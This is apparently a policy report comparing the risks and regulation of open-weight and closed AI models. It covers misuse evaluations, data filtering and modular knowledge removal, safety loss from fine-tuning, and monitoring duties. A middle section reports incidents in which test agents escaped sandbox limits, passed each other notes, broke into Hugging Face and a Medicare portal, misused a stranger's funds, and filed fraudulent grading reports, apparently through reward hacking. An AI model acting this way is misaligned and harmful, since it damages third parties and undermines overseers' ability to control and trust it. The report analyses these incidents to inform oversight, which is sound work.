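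The gap between open and closed models may therefore be smaller than the two scores suggest, but it doesn't disappear. Stealing weights from a well-defended company takes skill, and a thief may prefer to keep them secret, whereas publication gives them to everyone at once. A regulator could account for possible theft by making the higher limit conditional on security. The hosted model would keep its score of 40 only if outside auditors confirmed that the company could protect the weights and control its staff's access to them. If the company failed the audit, the regulator would judge the model on its score of 70, as if the weights were public.

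## How much misuse open release adds, and which safeguards last

A real regulator would struggle to obtain scores like 40 and 70. Testers have measured how well models do in hacking exercises and biology exams, but they have seldom measured how much extra harm people do because a developer published the weights. Evidence of that extra harm is strongest for fake sexual images, is growing quickly for hacking, and remains indirect for biological weapons.

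### Measuring added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the standard method for assessing marginal risk, which they adapted from computer security. It has six steps. One of their own examples, sexual images of real people made without consent, shows how it works:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures.
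2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop to fake such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older software to make more than 100,000 of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the result easily. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
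5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Platforms can still act against versions tailored to this purpose.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards in future models, for example, would do nothing about the models people already have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this risk and that defending against it looked hard. They reached the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this purpose.

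Kapoor and colleagues reached the second conclusion in February 2024, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can now build working attacks, which goes beyond finding flaws. Anyone repeating the exercise today would have to treat attack-building as a separate threat and look at the evidence again. The method allows for this because each verdict covers one threat at one time.

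Few studies complete all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left at least one step unfinished. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically make the comparison with existing tools.

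The added risk also depends on what the release is compared with. For a decision about whether anyone should have access to the model at all, the suitable comparison is a world without it, and the added risk includes everything the model helps attackers do. If the decision is whether to publish the model's weights, the suitable comparison is a hosted version of the same model, and the added risk includes only the help that the host would have blocked. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

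Their method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of publication, and it covers only threats people have already thought of.

### How far open models trail in hacking

A new open release adds little risk of misuse if attackers can already get the same help from other open models. The added risk therefore depends largely on how open models compare with one another and with the closed frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test to estimate that leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking.

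The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technically trained person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight needed an expert with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

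The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company's network. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

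The four-to-seven-month range comes from two different tests. It probably overstates the lag a little, because UK AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance. But real companies have defenders and alarms that the simulated networks lacked.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, and so may not need the best model, at least where failed attempts do not raise an alarm.

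Three later results complicate the estimate. In late July the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in about half the cases.

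GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a short analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Yet in the attack-building test that Blanco reported, it came close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months before. Because Barry used an index of hacking ability and Blanco's figures come from one test, the longer lag is probably the better guide to hacking in general, and the shorter one to turning a known flaw into an attack.

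Open models became much better at hacking between June and August, but their gap with closed models barely narrowed on these measures because closed models had made an unusually large jump in April. The risk from open models can therefore rise even when the gap stays about the same.

### The general lag

Estimates of the lag in overall ability vary more. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine sets of problems in five fields, two of which were not public. To combine the results, it used a method that psychologists developed for exams:

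P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of success. Choosing the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results makes it possible to compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks. CAISI then converts ability into points, and each extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

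DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored about 800 points and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, though it appeared only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate deserves more weight, but it compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open with closed.

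Two newer estimates of the lag between open and closed models are shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, measured the longest task a model can complete, in human working time. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models took to match scores closed models had already achieved.

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
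| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, after August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

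The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend, but every estimate is under a year and most are around six months or less. None measures the lag separately for biology, where a mistake could kill the most people.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In 2025, OpenAI tested for misuse risk more directly by maliciously fine-tuning gpt-oss. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues instead assumed a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, enough to train gpt-oss further but not to build a similar model from scratch. They then made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

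The comparison with o3 was about absolute danger. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A second comparison, with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, was about marginal risk.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. The extra training hardly improved its hacking. No model in the study, including o3, could get through any of the simulated networks without hints.

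OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues probably overstated the small addition they found in biology, because they gave the rival open models no similar training. They may also have understated how capable gpt-oss could become, since they used little training data and did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

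The study remains a good example of how to test, but its reassuring result from 2025 is out of date. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack without help. The British and OpenAI networks were different, so the two results don't show exactly how much models have improved, but a model that sometimes finishes such an attack is much more capable than models that could not get through easier ones without hints. The baseline has also risen, because a developer repeating the study now would compare its model with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model far more dangerous than gpt-oss could therefore seem to add little.

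The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence up to the end of 2025, concluded that open weights make misuse harder to prevent and trace. Its conclusions about the resulting harm were less certain. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But according to the report, it is hard to judge how much the need for materials and laboratory skill still holds novices back.

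### How small additions compound

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the small increases that Tse and colleagues warn about can add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of a certain kind of attack by no more than 10 per cent over what existing models already make possible. Five developers in turn publish models that each add exactly 10 per cent:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.61

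The risk is now 61 per cent higher than at the start, although every release passed. After ten such releases it would be about 2.6 times the original level.

Real risks need not grow so regularly. Defences may improve between releases. If they cut the risk by 5 per cent after each release, the total increase after five releases would be about 25 per cent instead of 61. Some releases may also add no risk because they only duplicate an existing model.

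Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A regulator could do this by measuring every release against the same starting point. If the limit were 25 per cent above that point, the first two releases would pass, at 10 and 21 per cent, and the third would fail, at 33 per cent.

The third developer might reasonably call this unfair, since its model adds no more than the first two did, but any fixed limit excludes those who arrive after it is reached. The stronger objection is that a fixed starting point becomes unrealistic as more models are released. If four such models are already public, blocking the fifth leaves the risk 46 per cent above the original level instead of 61 per cent, and the regulator has to decide whether that difference is worth the lost benefits. A fixed limit therefore works best if it comes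 into force before the first release that would exceed it.

### What remains after publication

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusal training. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can only hope to make undoing safeguards so expensive or difficult that most misusers give up.

Safeguards differ greatly in how much trouble they cause misusers. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview, sorts them into three groups. Some are part of the model. Others, such as filters on requests, are separate software. These still help honest companies build a safe product and may stop a careless or unskilled misuser. The third group is procedures, such as staged release.

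UK AISI's researchers rated two measures above the rest, though they described the ratings as their best guesses. One was controlling the training data, which reduces the danger of a release. The other was an audit with full access to the weights, which measures the danger before the developer decides whether to release the model. An auditor who can only send the model questions cannot find out what it could do after fine-tuning.

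Identifying marks in the weights can help investigators trace a modified model to its source. People can remove these marks with some effort, so UK AISI compares them to fingerprints, which help police even though criminals can wear gloves.

### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned something, safeguards don't need to hide it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, describes an experiment based on this idea. The researchers removed texts related to biological threats before training, and then tested whether an attacker could teach the model what it had missed.

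The filter worked in two stages, because checking hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computation. First, a simple program searched each document for a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model then classified each of the rest as being about a dangerous subject or ordinary biology. This second stage used less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the main model.

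The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was about 8 per cent of the data for the main phase and 9 per cent for the final phase. A third had the same strict filter in the main phase, but in the final phase the small language model restored some harmless documents, so the filter removed only about 5 per cent.

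The researchers tested the models' knowledge with an exam on subjects related to biological weapons, which contains no truly dangerous secrets. A model can score 46 per cent on the exam's four-option questions by choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model is never shown the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores in other subjects, from law to common sense.

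In the main test, the researchers trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering was more than ten times as durable. It also withstood ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, whereas the best rival safeguard soon stopped working. That matters because many people fine-tune models for innocent reasons and might accidentally disable a safeguard.

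#### How much protection this gives

O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand training steps is not much for a determined attacker. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. The researchers expect good training material to be scarcer than computing power. The exam and the documents behind it cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of actually dangerous knowledge would take rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

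Filtering failed when the researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, made up for this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together.

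This weakness is serious for a model that can search the web. It is less serious where the facts are easy to find, because a person could look them up without the model. The more worrying case is someone who intends misuse and has the right documents but cannot understand them, because a capable model could explain them.

The models in the experiment were also small and had no training as assistants. They answered exam questions, which is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. A frontier model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless texts. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether larger models need stricter filters.

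How well filtering works seems to depend on what the developer wants the model not to learn. It has worked best for whole fields of science, where the knowledge consists of precise facts from a limited set of documents. It has worked poorly for general tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up such tendencies without learning any particular facts.

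Filtering training data can also fail in biology if the filter is too weak. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on all the data, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving how often a fact appears in the training data evidently has a very different effect from removing it.

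Hacking is the harder problem because a model needs much the same knowledge to attack a program as to repair one, and that knowledge is close to ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the harmful knowledge from the useful. The best-tested safeguard for open weights therefore applies to biology and may not work for hacking, where the evidence of growing danger in open models is clearest.

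### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. To give them a full version, a developer would have to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. Amodei cited this work, by the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, as a way to make open-weight models safer.

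The method, called GRAM, adds a module for each dangerous subject, made up of a small group of extra parameters in every layer of the model. Training on general text updates the model's ordinary weights as usual. When the model trains on a virology paper, it still uses those weights to make predictions, but the training software mostly or entirely freezes them, so that what the model learns collects in the virology module. The developer can later delete that module, which removes most of the virology knowledge. Four modules give 16 possible versions of the model, since each can be present or absent.

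The researchers first tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories covering 48 topics. With the module for a topic deleted, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never been trained on stories about it. They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Restoring the knowledge with further training was about as hard as it was with a filtered model. The same kind of further training almost completely reversed the effect of a method that suppresses knowledge after the original training.

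GRAM beat filtering when some dangerous documents were unlabelled, as some will be in practice. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, filtering let the unlabelled dangerous texts through and the model learned from them. GRAM left all the modules switched on for unlabelled text, and much of the dangerous knowledge still ended up in the module meant for it.

Roland and colleagues also trained seven models of increasing size, up to 5 billion parameters. They scored each model by finding the point in an ordinary same-sized model's training at which it predicted a given kind of text equally well. On this measure, deletion worked better as the models grew, but larger models still knew more about the deleted subject in absolute terms than smaller ones did. A large enough model might therefore exceed a regulator's fixed limit on dangerous knowledge even after the developer had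 deleted the module.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the research as early. The company has not tried the method at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model, and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task. Some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

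A developer that used GRAM could offer the complete model to approved users on its own servers and publish a version without the dangerous modules. It would have to delete those modules from the published files, because anyone could switch a disabled module back on. The complete version would still be a target for theft.

### Whether an open model could pass

In a shared test with a realistic attack, an open-weight frontier model would have to rely on what its developer had kept out of the weights. In biology, experiments suggest that a filtered model could withstand a modest attack, but the result would depend on the budget and material allowed to the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens of text, whereas Wallace and colleagues imagined a team with millions of dollars. A model might withstand the first attacker but not the second, so a law that requires only a "realistic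 attack" would in effect let the evaluator decide the result. The test should also give the model documents and a web browser, because real users will have both and filtering is weakest when the model can use them.

Open models would probably reach a fixed limit on hacking ability about half a year after closed ones, and would then fail to meet it. No published method has been shown to remove a frontier model's ability to attack software while leaving it good at programming. Open-weight developers could publish weaker models, or wait until defenders had repaired enough software for the regulator to raise the limit.

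The test would also encourage developers to make two versions of each model, a complete one to host and a reduced one to publish. Legitimate virologists who need their own copy would then get only the reduced one.

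## Accidental harm from open and closed models

Filtering training data and deleting modules make a model less useful to people who intend harm. They do little to prevent accidents, which can begin when a hospital fine-tunes a model carelessly, or when an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) takes excessive steps to finish a task. Publishing a model's weights seems to have little effect on how accidents begin, but it has a much larger effect on who can notice and stop them.

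### Safety loss through ordinary fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals without noticing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and an open-weight one, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, going through each once. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

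| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The closed model lost more of its safety than the open-weight one, even though the training ran on OpenAI's own service. This shows that a developer hosting its own model does not prevent the problem, but the two models differ in too many ways to conclude that closed models are more fragile. For Llama, the researchers used the officially recommended settings. Faster and rougher training generally did more damage.

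Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites later research that found safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the model's parameters. Such a shallow change would be easy to disturb.

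Newer studies have found similar losses in medical models. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a medical exam barely changed, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. Both were less safe than their originals. The smaller model scored 4.50 against 5.60 and the larger 4.85 against 6.40, so greater size did not prevent the loss.

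Fine-tuning does not always make models less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made three families of models less safe but consistently made a fourth, UltraMedical, safer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary data did comparatively modest damage to the safety of three small open-weight models. They also noticed that some supposedly harmless datasets contain examples that content filters flag, which may explain part of the damage in earlier experiments.

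Most of these studies counted how often a model complied with harmful requests, which honest users rarely make. They show that a safeguard has weakened but give little evidence of how many people get hurt. The danger is greatest when people who modify a model assume its original safety tests still apply. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose makers trust the original model and don't check their own version.

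Repairs help, but the repaired model has to be tested. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still well above the original 5.5 per cent. *SafeTune* reports that adjusting the medical model's weights after training took about three seconds and raised its refusals to 72 per cent. In a separate run, the same kind of repair at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5 per cent, and the model lost much of its medical ability.

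A company that hosts fine-tuning can add refusal examples to every customer's data and test each new version before the customer uses it. A developer that publishes weights can supply the same examples and tests but cannot make anyone use them.

### Shared flaws and the patching problem

A flaw in one base model can make the many products built on it fail in the same way. Tse and colleagues say such flaws could include biases, vulnerabilities to attack and an ability to game monitoring. They give no figures for how often this happens, so the evidence is weaker than it is for fine-tuning.

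Correcting the base model does not correct the versions that others have made from it, because each contains an altered copy of the old weights. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use medical versions of a flawed open-weight model. The developer publishes a corrected model. The firms that made the medical versions must then fine-tune the new model and test it, and the hospitals must install the result. If the firms serving 60 per cent of the hospitals do the work, and 70 per cent of those hospitals install the new version, the share of hospitals that get the correction is

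0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The other 580 hospitals still have the flaw. A closed developer also has to redo its customers' fine-tuning, but it can do this itself and then switch off the old model.

Central updates can cause accidents too. OpenAI chose when users received its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025. A hospital with its own copy of a model can test an update on a few machines first, or ignore it. Published weights therefore make it harder to spread both corrections and faulty updates.

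The developer of an open-weight model can at least announce a known flaw and say which versions have it. The developer usually doesn't know who is running the model, so hosting platforms would have to show the warning too. Even then, someone who downloaded the files a year ago may never see it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented accidents of 2026 happened inside companies that develop closed models. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the trouble began two months earlier, when an agent could not finish a spreadsheet task because it had no internet access. It tried to get access through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. Other agents later began leaving each other notes there, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

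OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. Around that time an internal team saw agents exchanging notes and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the store offline and revoked their credentials. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to exchange notes.

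The agents then worked out that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test. Between 10 and 13 July they used leaked passwords and flaws in the company's systems to run code on its live servers and download four private code repositories. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part without the public version's filters. Nobody had told either model to attack another company.

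Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model had caused it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped the test and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down the research models and locked their weights. It found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July.

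Both the investigation and the shutdown depended on OpenAI's control of its models. Its records supplied the missing half of the evidence, and as far as anyone knows, it held every copy of the research model. If a stranger's agent had run on a published model and rented computers, the model's developer would have had no such records and no way to shut the agent down. The company renting out the computers might have had some records and some ability to stop it.

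The open-weight model in this incident, GLM-5.2, helped the defenders at Hugging Face understand the attack, but that is not evidence that it stopped the attack.

### The Medicare breach and other published cases

An OpenAI agent also broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

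In a later email to the agency, OpenAI said the model had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said nobody at that stage believed it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

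OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. The company emailed Services Australia four weeks later, on 10 September, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next afternoon. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened the delay in notifying the agency, but not the delay in discovering the breach.

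*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June and came to light months later. One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the owner had in effect abandoned it. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

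These cases suggest how training can produce such behaviour. A developer rewards an agent for completing tasks, and often uses another model to grade whether it succeeded. If the grader checks only the answer, an agent that cheats can still get the reward, and training then makes cheating more likely. Forlini reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks this may explain the Hugging Face attack. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. This mechanism is the same whether or not the developer later publishes the weights.

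Other companies besides OpenAI have had such accidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations after a misconfigured test gave them internet access, according to Clearwater (2026). In August UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test.

Companies with detailed logs find more incidents, and only some publish them, so this record doesn't show that closed models cause more accidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Accidents with open-weight models on private machines would rarely appear in such a catalogue.

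### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks for lack of evidence that publication makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and until then they keep the earlier framework's limits on it.

The accidents of 2026 mostly support this decision. They resulted from how OpenAI trained its agents and from weaknesses in its test environments, and an open-weight developer could make the same mistakes before publishing anything. But the cases come almost entirely from companies with closed models, so they are not evidence of what happens when thousands of strangers run a similar agent.

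Regulating open and closed models alike is harder to defend when an agent is already out of control and has to be stopped. OpenAI could lock the weights of its research model, but a developer cannot lock weights it has already published. Publishing the weights may not change the chance of such an accident, but it may make the accident last longer and do more damage. That is a reason to test open-weight agents more thoroughly before release, even if the limit on dangerous behaviour is the same for both.

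### Monitoring and the duties that depend on it

Who can observe a model's behavior after release depends on who runs it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate work. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could monitor it in much the same way, but the model's developer could not.

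Access to the records helps only if someone looks at them in time. OpenAI had the records of the Medicare breach from the first day. It did not extend its monitoring to all its testing and reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding success, until after several incidents. A law requiring monitoring only for products on sale would have missed most of the accidents OpenAI has published, because they happened in training or testing.

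Investigators also need records after an accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep information about an agent's activity, the system it belonged to and the tools it could use. The developer of an open-weight model can document the model, but only the organisation running an agent can record what the agent did.

A law could therefore give some accident duties to every developer, and attach the others to control of the running system:

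| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate agents in training and testing, and stop them when alarms sound | Developer | Developer |
| Report accidents during training and testing | Developer | Developer |
| Measure how ordinary fine-tuning affects safety | Developer, if it offers fine-tuning | Developer, before publication |
| Test each modified version | Developer or customer | Whoever modified it |
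| Announce known flaws and provide a correction | Developer | Developer |
| Install the correction | Developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Monitor use and keep records | Developer and deployer | Whoever runs the model |
| Stop a misbehaving agent | Developer or deployer | Whoever runs the model |

The duties in the last three rows are realistic for a hospital or a company that sells access to an open-weight model, but much less so for someone experimenting at home, who may have no monitoring and may not know that a correction exists. This hardly matters for a weak model, but for an agent that can break into other companies' systems, the developer's tests before publication may be the only check.

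## What science gains from open weights and loses from restrictions

A rule that delays or blocks the publication of a model's weights affects scientists as well as attackers. Some research is impossible without the weights. Much other research needs only a capable model that answers questions, and most of the models scientists download are far too small for frontier rules to cover. The rule would mainly hurt people who study the most capable models and researchers whose questions or data a hosted service will not or cannot accept.

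### Which research needs the weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) sorts studies by what they try to establish. A mathematician who gets a proof from a hosted model needs no further access to the model, because anyone can check the proof. Limited access becomes a problem when researchers want to say how a model generally behaves, or why.

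| Aim of the research | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that a model can do something | Enough | Enough |
| Produce an answer that others can check | Enough | Enough |
| Measure one model's behaviour | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if the version stays fixed and researchers can separate the model from the software around it | Enough |
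| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | As above, and only if the service reveals enough information | Enough |
| Examine the internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may also require training data or code |

A hosted service may add hidden instructions, web search and filters to a model, and a researcher who gets an odd answer cannot tell which of these caused it. A doctor testing a model on diagnoses would also want to know how confident it is, and most methods for estimating this use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. A service that returns only text hides those probabilities, and asking the model to state its confidence does not reliably recover them.

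### Looking inside a model

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) examined whether small models' refusals of dangerous biology questions hold up under slight changes. DeLeeuw questioned the models and also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The questioning could have been done on a hosted model, but reading the internal activity required the weights. DeLeeuw did the work over one weekend, mostly on consumer hardware, and calls the evidence preliminary. The study shows that an outsider can do this kind of research with little time and modest equipment once somebody has published a model's weights.

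But small models may not behave like frontier ones. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Without such releases, outsiders would depend on developers' findings or on special access. Not all safety research needs another developer's weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models for the data-filtering experiment because they had to control what the models learned throughout training.

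### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Hosted models can change between one experiment and the next. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which performance varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 part because both versions are no longer available.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how common this problem is in research on language technology. They used a language model to extract the names of the models used in 74,029 papers, checked a sample by hand, and compared the names with the providers' retirement dates. Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026:

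- 71.6 per cent of those papers relied on at least one version that its provider had deprecated, meaning marked for retirement;
- 34.3 per cent relied on at least one version that its provider had already shut down;
- in 1,348 papers, every closed model from these providers was gone.

These are probably underestimates, since only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave the exact version. Once a model is retired, other researchers cannot check a paper's conclusions by repeating the experiment, though this does not make the conclusions wrong.

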